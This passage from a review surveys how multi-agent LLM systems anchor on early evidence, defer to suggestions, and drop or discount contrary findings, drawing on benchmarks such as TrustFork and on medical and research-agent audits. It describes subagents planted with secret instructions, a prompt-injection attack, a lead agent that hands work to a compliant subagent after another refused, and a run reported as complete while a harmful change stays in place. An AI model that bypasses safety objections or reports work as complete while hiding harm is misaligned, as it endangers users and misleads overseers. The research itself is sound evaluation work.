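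Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied a task closer to research. They generated small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 one-sentence documents, a question and a known answer. An agent could take up to eight actions to search and open the documents. In one condition the user's message suggested a wrong answer, and in another it suggested no answer. Both conditions used the same documents, including some that supported the right answer and opposed the suggested one (counter-evidence).

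The table shows how much the wrong suggestion lowered both accuracy and the share of runs in which the agent's searches returned any counter-evidence. Negative numbers are small increases.

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in runs that found counter-evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
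| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

After receiving a wrong suggestion, the two GPT models searched for different things and so mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 found it about as often as they did without the suggestion but still lost accuracy, so their problem arose after they had found the evidence. The three newer Claude models showed no harm. An average over the nine models would hide these differences. Greater capability does not explain them all, since the stronger GPT model did about as badly as the weaker one.

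These were single agents, and a user supplied the wrong hypothesis, so some of the effect may be deference to the user. A subagent's situation is fairly similar, because the lead agent's brief can suggest an answer in the same way. The situation of a lead agent that formed the hypothesis itself is less similar.

The best evidence about lead agents comes from TrustFork, a safety benchmark that *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces to study whom a lead agent trusts. A user asks for an ordinary task, such as installing a tool or summarizing a web page, but the task contains a hidden danger, such as a script that deletes files. Three of the lead agent's four subagents serve the user, and the fourth has secret instructions to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or seek more control. The lead agent cannot inspect or change the files itself, so it depends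 on the subagents' reports.

Mao and colleagues combined 30 scenarios with 63 settings to make 1,890 tasks. The settings varied how many subagents the lead agent had to consult and what it was shown about each one's model. The team tested eight models as lead agents in three harnesses (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), which gave 16 model-harness combinations and 27,826 valid runs. A judge model labeled each run. Its labels matched those of human experts on the study's central measure in 92.7% of 96 runs.

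In the eight systems that used OpenCode, 73.2% of tasks contained no evidence contradicting any response when lead agents chose how many subagents to consult, and 48.8% contained none when they had to consult all four. Not all of this missing evidence is a failure, since subagents that rightly agree have nothing to contradict. But the harness loses some evidence before it reaches the lead agent. A response safer than the risky one was visible to the lead agent in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode and 51.3% under Pi, but in only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when the harness had launched every requested subagent.

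Consulting more subagents produced more evidence both for and against the risky response. Among tasks with at least one unsafe response, consulting all four subagents raised the share with evidence supporting the risky response from 39.0% to 64.5%, and the share with evidence against it from 16.2% to 35.2%. The subagents often inspected the same files, and when one checked only whether a tool was correctly installed, its report could seem to show that the tool was safe.

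In TrustFork, the researchers varied what a lead agent expected of its subagents but did not give it different hypotheses, so the study does not show that a hypothesis stopped the lead agent from seeking contrary evidence. The lead agent obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when labels correctly showed which subagents belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. So what a lead agent expects of its subagents can affect which reports it receives. The labels may not account for the whole difference, though, because the researchers paired each setting with a particular set of models, and in their published examples the models change along with the labels.

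### When the first evidence counts for more

Under Bayes' rule, the order in which an agent reads a set of reports doesn't affect its final probability, because the reports' likelihood ratios have the same product in any order. If an agent's answer depends on which report it read first, it isn't following Bayes' rule, unless the order itself carries information. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this undue influence of early information.

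Xiao and Yu tested anchoring with a page of three search results: one supported the right answer, one supported a wrong answer, and one was neutral. They changed only the order, swapping the result that supported the right answer with the one that supported the wrong answer. Putting the wrong answer's result first increased adoption of that answer by between 7.6 and 66.0 percentage points in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to support a conclusion. The agents had only three actions, so they could not check much, and several models declined to answer in most runs.

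When the agents instead received all five relevant documents in full at the start, the order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models. The comparison is inexact because the researchers also shuffled the remaining documents and the agents no longer had to choose what to open. Still, the result suggests that position may matter little in current models when a lead agent reads all its reports together and the reports are very short. A lead agent that reads early reports and then decides what to investigate next is more like the searching agents, which did show anchoring.

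Anchoring worked differently in different models. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened the right document, but it did in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't. The order seems to have affected which documents it read. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in 181 runs and adopted the wrong answer in 66%. These percentages may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted any incorrect answer that mentioned the wrong candidate's name as adopting that candidate.

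Work already done can also keep an agent on the wrong path. In another test, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier steps, which either pursued a dead end or did neutral work of the same length. The dead-end record reduced agents' chance of switching to a productive line of search by 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next and by 3.6 to 17.4 points for seven other models, but did not affect MiniMax M2.5. Telling agents that the earlier work was someone else's made no detectable difference, so the effect probably does not depend on attachment to their own work. If this carries over to lead agents, a dead end in a subagent's report could hold them back as much as one of their own.

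A related failure appears in agents that keep a running summary. *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which one 8-billion-parameter model performs two roles. The Planner sees the question and the current summary, and decides what to search for next. The Synthesizer reads the results and rewrites the summary. The agent has no subagents, but the Synthesizer's job resembles that of a lead agent that updates a draft after each round of reports.

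The researchers read a sample of the agent's wrong answers on BrowseComp and found a recurring pattern. When search results conflicted, the Synthesizer sometimes wrote a false claim from an authoritative-looking source into the summary. In later rounds, the agent tended to look for evidence that supported the claim, and the claim biased how it read correct evidence.

Wu and colleagues give no count of these cases, so the pattern could be common or rare. They also did not rerun the searches with the false claim removed, which would have shown whether it caused the later errors. They propose that the Synthesizer should check for contradictions and search again when it finds one, but did not test this.

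### Discounting contrary evidence that arrives

TrustFork's central measure is how often the lead agent adopts a risky response, or lets the subagent that gave it do the work, in runs where another subagent contradicted that response. The rate averaged 72.0% over the 16 systems, ranging from 48.0% for Minimax-M3 under OpenClaw to 100% for Kimi-K2.6 under OpenCode. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model than those in many earlier studies, had a rate of 48.6% under OpenCode.

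The high percentage seems to describe a small part of the benchmark. Mao and colleagues list only 760 runs, about 2.7% of the total, in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, so the rates for individual systems may rest on few cases. The measure also does not track harm very well. Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 had the highest rates under OpenCode, at 92.0% and 100%, but left the least damage. The researchers conclude that a lead agent can make poor decisions and still have a low harm score. These lead agents may instead have often used harmless parts of a risky response, which the measure would still count against them.

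The 72.0% is also hard to compare with the Bayesian standard, because the lead agent did not know that the risky subagent was untrustworthy by design, and the study did not measure how strong each contradiction was. A vague warning might justify only a small change. The experiments with labels are more informative, because a false label gives the lead agent no real evidence about which response is correct.

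In tasks where contradicting evidence had arrived, swapping the model names of two subagents raised adoption of the risky response from 58.0% to 69.9%. An accurate model name can be a reasonable guide to reliability, much like the weight α in the Bayesian update, but the swapped names were false. This comparison has the same problem with the choice of models, but a separate test points in the same direction. When the researchers hid all identity labels from Minimax-M3, in all three harnesses it became somewhat better at revising its decisions after new evidence.

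The lead agent often had a safer response available but did not use it. When it consulted all four subagents and at least one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was present in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Evidence against the risky response was present in only 35.2% of such tasks, so many of the safer responses probably did not mention the danger. A subagent that does its own part safely without mentioning the danger gives the lead agent little reason to distrust the others.

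In one published run, a lead agent bypassed a subagent's explicit objection. The user asked Kimi-K2.6 to add an address to a file that controls where a computer sends its network traffic. Subagent A refused because the address was unknown, and explained the security risk. The lead agent then gave the job to subagent B, which called the change safe and made it. Mao and colleagues use this run as an example of a lead agent failing to gather evidence, because it did not call the other two subagents. But the task limited it to two subagents, and it had already received A's warning, so the run is at least as good an example of discounting evidence.

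Lead agents also gave less weight to corrections from subagents in their own model family. After a same-family correction, the lead agent still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. Models in the same family may share errors, so their agreement should count for less, but a shared error cannot explain why two models reached opposite conclusions. The study does not establish why lead agents discounted same-family corrections, or how strong the evidence was in each group.

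Experiments on single agents suggest that requiring an agent to read the other side does not reliably improve its accuracy. Xiao and Yu added instructions to seek counter-evidence or read both sides. In some cases the agents opened counter-evidence more often but became less accurate. In others, accuracy improved with little change in what they opened. A log showing that a lead agent received a contrary report is therefore weak evidence that the report affected its decision.

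### Accepting a finding and leaving it out

A lead agent could also accept a contrary finding and then omit it from the answer. It might conclude that the certificate has probably lapsed, but write a paragraph about the supplier's quality controls that never mentions March. None of these experiments shows a lead agent doing this, mainly because they measure decisions and do not check whether each finding appears in the final text.

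In a similar case, from a TrustFork run with GLM-4.7, the user asked for notes on the AI chip market, based on a page that also contained a malicious instruction to change a phone number in another file. Subagent C identified the instruction as an attack, but subagent B had already changed the number. The lead agent reported the finished notes as the completed task and left the changed number in place, which suggests that it overlooked or discounted C's warning. Either way, the user received an answer that looked complete.

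The other failure pattern that Wu and colleagues identified in IterSynth is a clearer case of omission. On questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, the agent had to connect several facts. The Synthesizer sometimes recorded two facts correctly but left out how they were related, and the Planner then reached a wrong conclusion from the summary. In the supplier example, one report might give the supplier's certificate number, and another might state that a certificate with that number lapsed in March. If the summary mentions the supplier's certificate and a lapsed certificate but omits the number, it loses the contrary finding that the supplier's certificate lapsed, even though everything left in the summary is true.

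This pattern doesn't require a prior hypothesis, and summarizers without one also drop details. As with the other pattern, the researchers observed it in a small model with no subagents and did not report how often it occurred.

An experimenter could also separate these failures by varying the hypothesis while keeping the reports the same. Before the lead agent wrote its answer, the experimenter would ask it how likely the certificate was to be valid. If that probability barely moved after the register report, the lead agent had discounted the report. If it fell by about the right amount but the answer didn't mention the lapse, the lead agent had lost the finding while writing. The lead agent would also need to be able to request further searches, so that the experimenter could see whether the hypothesis changed what it looked for. The experimenter would have to check the stated probabilities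 against known outcomes because, as Papamarkou and colleagues note, agents can be systematically overconfident when asked how likely they are to succeed.

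## What audits of agent transcripts find

Auditors read the transcripts of runs that no experimenter interfered with and count the failures. Unlike researchers who plant a fact or suggest a wrong answer, they don't decide in advance what a team of agents could lose, so audits should give a better idea of how often losses happen without interference. But the results depend heavily on how the auditors define a failure and what total they divide by.

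### How an audit produces a rate

Researchers collect full transcripts, including the messages between agents, and read a sample to see what goes wrong. They sort the problems into failure codes, each with a written definition. People or a language model then label the other transcripts with these codes, and the researchers count the labels.

Two readers may disagree about whether a code applies, so researchers usually have several people label the same transcripts. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

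κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting agreement for chance matters most when a failure is rare. If two people each mark 5% of transcripts at random, they agree on 90.5%, because both usually mark nothing, but kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0. A high kappa shows that people apply a definition consistently, but they can still overlook the same omission.

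The same upstream losses can produce rates that differ several times over, depending on whether they are counted per task or per question. In one test in *ArcticSwarm* (2026), an orchestrator running on GPT-5 gave its subagents 9,016 tasks while answering questions from BrowseComp. By the time it gave its answers, 634 tasks had ended in an error and 498 were still running, together 12.6% of the total. Each question involved about seven tasks, and 36.3% of the questions had at least one that failed or was unfinished.

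### Medical teams that settle on a wrong answer

The audit closest to the question of minority findings concerns medicine. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six frameworks in which agents discuss a medical question:

| Framework | How it reaches an answer |
|---|---|
| ColaCare | A meta-agent combines the doctor agents' views, the doctors review the result, and a decision-maker answers |
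| MedAgents | A meta-agent combines the views of specialists chosen for the case, who review its report until they agree or run out of rounds |
| MAC | Agents debate as general experts, and a supervisor decides whether they agree |
| HealthcareAgent | Reviewers check a first analysis for ethical problems, emergencies and errors, and a decision-maker combines everything |
| MDAgents | A moderator sends easy questions to one agent and harder ones to a panel or a series of teams |
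| ReConcile | Agents revise their answers after reading each other's, then hold a vote weighted by confidence |

The agents that combine views in the first five frameworks do much the same job as a lead agent. However, the other agents all read the same case rather than searching for information, so a minority view is a different reading of shared evidence, not a fact that only one agent had the chance to find.

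Each of the six frameworks answered 100 questions from each of six datasets. MedQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA contain text questions, while PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE contain questions about medical images. Each framework was run with four models for each type of question, for a total of 14,400 cases, and all the agents in a case ran on the same model. Collaboration had mixed effects on accuracy. All six frameworks raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy on MedXpertQA, from 66% to between 69% and 73%. They all lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on PubMedQA, from 77% to between 67% and 72%.

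GPT-5.2 proposed failure labels for 720 transcripts, and two clinical experts merged the labels into ten codes. Two experts then separately labeled another 360 transcripts. They reached an average kappa of 0.76 and reported no new kinds of failure. For the main count, Gemini-3-Flash checked every case at fixed steps while the agents worked, without affecting what they did.

Three of the codes concern how an agent combines views. The first, suppression of a correct minority view, applied to 5.11% of cases. It requires that a correct minority view appeared before the wrong final answer. In one VQA-RAD case, a minority correctly saw enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the synthesis kept the majority's reading that they were normal.

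The second code, authority bias, applied to 28.76% of cases. In these, the combining agent preferred a view because of the speaker's role or the style of the text, without checking it against the case. In one example, two specialists chose answer A for a pelvic scan, but the combining agent followed the agent labeled "Radiology" and chose B, so authority bias can override a majority as well as a minority. Every agent ran on the same model, which made the label poor evidence of greater skill. The rate was between 41% and 48% on the three image datasets and below 25% on the text datasets.

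The third code, neglect of contradictions, applied to 5.48% of cases. In one case, three specialists all chose answer E but relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, which counting votes would not reveal. The meta-agent called the conflict a difference in terminology.

Adding the three rates together would not give the rate of dropped findings, because the definitions don't match a dropped finding exactly. A synthesizer that mentions a correct minority view and explains why it rejected it has not dropped the view, but it can still receive the suppression code. The contradiction code also covers the reverse error, in which an unsupported minority claim of an abnormality overturns a well-supported majority.

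All three failures were more common at later synthesis steps:

| Failure | Share of cases | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct minority view suppressed | 5.11% | 3.75% | 17–19% | 17–19% |
| Authority bias | 28.76% | 35.30% | 63.23% | 68.75% |
| Contradictions neglected | 5.48% | 3.39% | 53.23% | 69.79% |

Each round's rate includes only cases that reached that round's synthesis step, which is why the first-round rate for authority bias can exceed its share of all cases. ColaCare and MedAgents stop when the reviewers agree, so the cases that continue have more disagreement and are probably harder. The increase therefore does not necessarily mean that synthesizers get worse with each round.

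Zhu and colleagues also report two rates for each code. The per-audit rate treats every check as a separate unit. The per-case rate counts a case once if any of its checks found the failure. For agents that failed to use the specialist knowledge their role called for, the per-audit rate was 17.73% of 68,733 checks and the per-case rate was 42.73% of 12,451 cases. With about 5.5 checks per case, independent failures would have affected

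1 − (1 − 0.1773)^5.5 ≈ 66% of cases.

The observed rate is much lower, so the failures must have clustered in certain cases.

A per-case rate also tends to make frameworks with more steps look worse. Authority bias affected 49.44% of cases in MedAgents but 10.6% in HealthcareAgent, which combines views once. The number of steps does not explain the whole difference, because MedAgents' rate was already 42.4% at its first synthesis step.

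The audit did not check ReConcile for the three combining failures because a formula counts its agents' votes and no agent combines their views. ReConcile can still lose correct minority views, because the agents who hold them can be outvoted or abandon their answer during the discussion. The audit also excluded the questions that MDAgents gave to a single agent, which left only 476 of that framework's cases.

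### Ignored input and withheld information

Many later studies use codes from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes it as a set of 14 codes that a language model applied to 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks.

Two of its codes are close to a dropped finding. *LumiMAS* (2025) summarizes "information withholding" as an agent failing to share critical data, and "ignored other agent's input" as an agent disregarding what another contributed. The first is a form of upstream loss. The second includes synthesis loss, but it could also apply to an agent that ignores another agent's advice about how to do its work.

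*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives MAST's shares for three broad categories of failure, based on just over 200 transcripts. "Inter-agent misalignment", the category that contains both codes, accounts for 36.94%. The three shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures and don't show how many runs had a failure. *Maat* (2026) omits the frequencies of individual codes because they differ between revisions of MAST.

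*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives figures for individual codes, which it describes as rates in its own agents' transcripts. The rate is 0.8% for withheld information and 1.9% for ignored input. The category that contains both codes totals 32.3%, and also includes problems such as drifting off the task (7.4%) and failing to ask for clarification (6.8%). Using the whole category to measure lost information would overstate it about twelvefold.

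The MAST codes also fit some cases badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. MAST has no specific code for this, so the paper classifies it as communication breakdown. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds a narrower code, "delegation without integration", and treats ignored input as the closest MAST code. It also notes that agents in the systems used to develop MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. These agents may therefore see more of each other's work than subagents with separate context windows do.

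Some audit software separates losses by where they occur. *MANTA* (2026) has one flag for evidence that agents gathered but that is missing from the synthesis input, and another for important content lost when the software shortens a message. Both flags detect only losses that occur before synthesis.

### Audits of research and code agents

Three other audits cover agents that investigate a question. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that answer questions about software. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) and *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examine agents that write research reports.

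| Audit | Subagents | Code nearest to a dropped finding | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | Yes, a planner delegates the searching | Coordination breakdown | 414 of 990 failures |
| Yu and colleagues | None in the paper's description of the agents | Contradiction neglect and sourcing bias | 10 of 100 reports by one system, 23 of 100 by another |
| *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* | Results do not separate systems with and without them | Insufficient evidence integration, one of the retrieval failures | Over 32% of failures for retrieval as a whole |

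The software study is the most relevant because its planner sends a subagent to search the files, as a lead agent would. Four models answered 720 questions each in this way. The same models answered 65.2% of the questions correctly as single agents with a search index, compared with 46.2% as a planner and subagent. The index may account for much of the difference.

The code "coordination breakdown" covers both a subagent that returned nothing useful and a planner that received a good result but didn't use it. Only the second is a synthesis loss, so the count of breakdowns does not show how common synthesis losses were. In 91% of the breakdowns, the planner still gave a fluent, confident answer, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

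The 414 breakdowns make up 41.8% of the failures but 14.4% of all 2,878 runs. Assuming that a breakdown requires a hand-off, they make up 17.3% of the 2,395 runs in which the planner delegated at least once. The last figure is the most useful for judging the risk of delegation because it excludes runs with no hand-off.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled each failed run with one cause. Two of the researchers independently labeled a sample of 400 failures and agreed on the causes with a kappa of 0.78. Their consensus labels matched the model's with a kappa of 0.82, so the labeling seems fairly reliable.

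Audits that record only one cause of failure per run can miss neglected contradictions. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 200 research reports and allowed several error labels for each. They found that 33 reports overlooked conflicting sources or relied too heavily on one source. Only 3 of these had no other error. The other 30 also contained unsupported claims, drifted away from the question, or both, so a single label per report might have left most of the neglected contradictions uncounted.

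*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends labeling the first failure that materially reduced the run's chance of success, because counting every symptom gives long runs too much weight. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but a finding dropped during synthesis is lost near the end of a run, often after an earlier mistake, so the audit may not count it. The guide also warns that the mix of failures in one audit describes the tasks and systems in that audit, not a general base rate. It mentions a project whose early failure codes omitted the failures that turned out to dominate its transcripts.

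Yu and colleagues also tested agents that search for a single fact. They used the label "observation neglect" when an agent retrieved relevant information but failed to use it. Across four benchmarks, MiroThinker-30B received this label 50 times in 403 tasks and GPT-5-mini only 6 times. GPT-5-mini may have had less evidence to neglect because it stopped too early more often (174 times, compared with 18 for MiroThinker-30B).

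The OPPO team developed its failure codes, called DEFT, from about 1,000 research reports. Five language models proposed codes, starting from a list based partly on MAST, and three experts helped refine them into 14. When the team checked 36 records from two systems it had set aside, it found no failure that needed a new code. Generation was the largest category, with over 39% of failures, and agents in this category often wrote professional-looking content without support. Retrieval accounted for 32%. That category includes poor fact-checking as well as insufficient evidence integration, the code closest to a dropped finding, so that code covers at most 32% of failures.

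The team converts the number of errors E in each category, over 100 tasks, into a score:

score = 100 × cos(E/100 × π/2).

Reversing the formula gives 15 retrieval errors for Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, which scored 97.23, and 74 for O3 Deep Research, which scored 39.71. A reader who mistook 97.23 for a success rate would expect about 3 errors.

### Why audits find fewer losses than experiments

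In *AgentCollabBench*, the combining agent lost the planted identifier in about a quarter of the runs where branches met, while the medical audit found a suppressed minority view in about one case in twenty. These rates are easier to compare as products of three shares:

runs flagged = runs with a finding to lose × share of those that lose it × share of losses that the labeler notices.

In a planted-fact experiment, the first share is 100% and the second is nearly as high, because a program that searches for an exact string detects nearly every loss. Both shares can be much smaller in an audit.

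The agents often agree. In the medical audit, only 235 of MAC's 2,395 cases went to a second round, so the supervisor found a first-round consensus in about 90% of cases. The supervisor may have missed some disagreements, but most of those cases probably had no correct minority view to suppress.

In the debates that He and colleagues studied, the GPT-4o judge rejected 105 of the 175 correct minority answers, or 60%. Those 105 losses are only 6.0% of all 1,754 questions, which is close to the medical audit's 5.11%. A suppression rate of 5% could therefore come from a synthesizer that rejects most of the correct minority views it receives, or from one that rejects few of them if correct minorities are common.

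The two studies can be compared more directly on MedXpertQA, where the medical audit found suppression in 6.81% of cases and Ji and colleagues measured a retention gap of 13 to 14 points by checking every agent's answer against the answer key. This difference does not necessarily mean that the auditor missed half the losses, because Ji and colleagues used a different model and teams of five. With ten options per question, some of the answers their systems lost were probably lucky guesses. Their gap also includes questions on which the agents split without a majority.

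Labelers miss some failures, and the missed ones matter most when a failure is rare. To validate their auditor, Zhu and colleagues had medical experts review 200 checks in which it had found a failure and 200 in which it had not. The experts rejected 48 of the 200 failures and found 6 that the auditor had missed. The paper reports an average sensitivity of 0.965, meaning the auditor found 96.5% of the real failures in this sample. But the auditor had flagged half the checks in the sample, a far larger share than it flags when a failure is rare.

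If the auditor flagged 5 of every 100 checks and made errors at the same rates, about 76% of its flags, or 3.8, would be real failures. It would also miss failures in 3% of the other 95 checks, or about 2.9. It would then find only 57% of the real failures, and the true failure rate would be 6.7%, not 5%. This estimate is rough because it rests on six missed failures and pools all ten codes, but it shows that the published sensitivity is a poor guide to how well the auditor detects rare failures.

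An omission is also harder to notice than a false statement, because the labeler has to compare every report with the answer and know which missing findings were correct. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues gave their labeling model a compact record of each run instead of the full transcript, which may have made this comparison harder. They also coded only answers that scored below 50 out of 100. Another 19.4% of the answers from the planner and subagent were partly correct, and an otherwise sound answer missing one finding would probably be among those or among the passes.

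A labeler may find no errors in a run that ends in a wrong answer. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, Yu and colleagues' judge found no reasoning or search-strategy errors in 45 of MiroThinker-30B's 100 runs, but only 42 of the 100 answers were correct. At least three of the runs labeled error-free therefore gave wrong answers.

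## What builders of deployed research systems report

Companies that run research systems have records of far more runs than academic auditors do, but they publish little of this data. Most public evidence comes from bug reports and from engineering posts, which explain design decisions and mention failures in passing.

### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the system behind Claude's Research feature. The lead agent plans the investigation and starts several subagents, often three to five at once. It waits for all of them to finish, combines their findings, and decides whether to start more. Anthropic describes search as compression and the subagents as filters that condense what they read into the most important material for the lead agent. In its example, subagents search for AI agent companies and return a list, which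 the lead agent uses to compile the answer.

When the research is finished, a separate CitationAgent goes through the documents and the written report to find where the citations belong. Like other citation checks, this helps the user verify the report's claims but does not check for findings that the report left out.

Anthropic's automatic grading has a similar gap, because none of its five criteria involves comparing the answer with the subagents' reports. A model judge scored answers on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. An answer was complete if it covered every aspect the user had asked about, as the answer "certified" does.

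On Anthropic's internal evaluation, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Anthropic does not publish the underlying scores or any rate of lost findings. Like the BrowseComp gains, the 90.2% gain was measured after any findings were lost.

Much of the gain probably came from reading more. By Anthropic's figures, single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so adding subagents multiplies token use by almost 4. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic's example of a task that suits subagents is naming the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. Each subagent's findings fill a different part of that answer, so the reports are unlikely to conflict. A system could do well on such tasks and still handle contradictory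 reports badly.

Users complained that the system's agents were "not finding obvious information", and at first Anthropic couldn't see why. It considered bad search queries, poor sources and tool failures, all of which come before synthesis. It then added full production tracing, which records what the agents do at each step and let its engineers diagnose failures systematically. Anthropic does not say how often each of the three causes was responsible, and it does not blame synthesis for the complaints.

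Anthropic also monitors patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions but, to protect users' privacy, not the contents of individual conversations. These patterns could reveal that a subagent failed or that the lead agent started too many subagents. They would probably not reveal a dropped finding, which shows only in the contents.

Anthropic did identify some upstream problems. Human testers noticed that early agents chose pages optimized for search engines over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. Vague briefs also caused problems. When three subagents were told to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips while the other two both investigated supply chains in 2025. Agreement between those two would have been weak evidence because they had done the same work.

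### Passing files instead of retellings

In an appendix to the post, Anthropic advises developers to let subagents save their work in a file or another external store and pass the lead agent a short reference to it. This is meant to limit a "game of telephone", in which information is lost as agents repeat it to one another. Anthropic says this works particularly well for structured output, such as code, reports and charts. It gives no measurement of how much information this preserves.

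Experiments give the advice some support. In Liu's game worlds, the chain of agents recovered much of its lost score when each writer could consult the full record. In AgentCollabBench, every tracer survived when its holder could send messages directly to all the other agents. But a file only keeps the finding available. The lead agent still has to open the file, notice the March date and include it in the answer.

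Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a later guide, again warns of a "telephone game". Some teams had built systems with separate agents for planning, execution, review and iteration, and found that the systems lost context at every handoff. The guide recommends splitting work only where the parts need little shared context, as with research into Asian and European markets. It estimates that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, but does not estimate how much information they lose.

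One of the guide's code examples shows how easily a finding could be lost before it reaches the lead agent. A customer says that an order isn't working. A subagent reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history, and the support agent receives 50 to 100 tokens containing the order's status and date. That may be enough, but if the customer had already returned the same product twice, the support agent wouldn't know. The guide recommends this kind of isolation when developers can say in advance what the subagent should extract, which is often impossible in open-ended research.

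The guide also recommends verification subagents, which test finished work against explicit criteria. They work well partly because they need little information about how the work was made. This is a weakness when findings have been dropped, because a verifier that receives only the answer cannot detect that a subagent's report contradicted it.

*Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, sums up the advice as "Pass artifacts, not retellings". In its diagram, the original file contains evidence, source links, measurements, qualifiers and open questions. The first summary has only evidence, measurements and a conclusion, and a summary of that summary has only the conclusion. The slides give no data to show that details are lost in this order, although the summaries Peters and Chin-Yee studied also tended to lose qualifications.

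### A table with 19 flights missing

Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, measured what happens when a model repeats data instead of passing it on. The study used AwardWise, a deployed agent that searches for flights bookable with loyalty points. In the deployed version, search results go into a data store and appear on the user's screen without the model retyping them. If the user asks for only morning flights, the model chooses the filter settings and ordinary software applies them.

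Hoang compared the deployed version with a rebuilt one in which the model read all the flights and wrote out the table itself after every request. Both versions ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the same saved search results. Over 24 scripted conversations, each repeated three times, the deployed version answered 92.3% of the 339 scored requests correctly, and the rebuilt version answered 45.7% correctly. A correct answer had to include the right number of flights and the right details for each one.

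Table size made most of the difference. When Hoang varied only the number of rows, the rebuilt version's accuracy fell from 83% with 5 rows to 6% with 100. The deployed version made no mistakes in the 93 runs of this test.

In one conversation, the rebuilt version had 74 flights to show but listed only 55. All 55 were real and their details were correct, so a check of only the listed flights would have given the answer a perfect score. The user then asked for the afternoon flights. There were 11, but the model started from its own shortened list and returned 45. Hoang audited 99 failed answers from the tests of table size, and 96 of them similarly showed real flights but the wrong set.

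More capable models handled larger tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors on tables with up to 25 rows, but it was right only half the time with 198 rows. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than either Gemini model and might handle far larger tables.

Repeating one tool's table is a different task from combining several agents' reports. The flights did not contradict each other, and a correct table had to include every row that matched the request. A lead agent is supposed to leave out most of its material, so the 45.7% does not measure how often lead agents drop findings. The study does show that a model can omit information without saying so, even when nothing else in its input conflicts with that information.

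The deployed version's solution is also hard to copy in a research system. Software can select afternoon flights because the rule is exact, but there is no equally exact rule for deciding whether an official register outweighs a trade directory. A research system could still use the method for parts of its output, for example by showing each subagent's source list unchanged beside the lead agent's answer.

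Hoang works for the company that operates AwardWise, and the conversations imitate an expert's searches instead of sampling real traffic. The supplier's terms prevent publication of the flight data, so outsiders cannot check the missing 19 flights against the original table. Retyping was also not the only difference between the two versions, because the deployed one kept the original records between requests. But the effect of table size appeared at the first filter request, when there was no earlier answer to corrupt, so retyping alone seems enough to cause it.

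### When software discards the synthesis

In January 2026, developers fixed a fault in CAIPE, a multi-agent system for running software platforms. CAIPE grew out of an internal Cisco project, according to Outshift, part of Cisco. A supervising agent delegates work to specialized agents that deploy software, update tickets or search documentation. It then combines their results much as a lead agent does, though CAIPE is not primarily a research system.

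*Multi-Agent Synthesis Fix* (Aradhyula, 2026) describes the fault using a request that involved three agents. One looked up applications, one searched a collection of documents, and one searched a GitHub repository. The user saw all three agents' output stream on the screen, but the final answer contained only one agent's response.

The cause was a marker in the software that recorded whether a subagent had finished. The marker changed to "true" when the first agent finished. The software checked the marker before handling each new piece of streamed text and skipped the text if it was true, so it skipped text from the other agents and the supervisor's synthesis. With no synthesis to show, it used a single agent's response as the final answer.

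Aradhyula identifies the final answer as the last agent's response in the summary, but as the first agent's in the explanation of the cause. In both versions, the supervisor's synthesis never became the final answer. It is unclear how users could have seen every agent's output if the software skipped everything after the first agent's.

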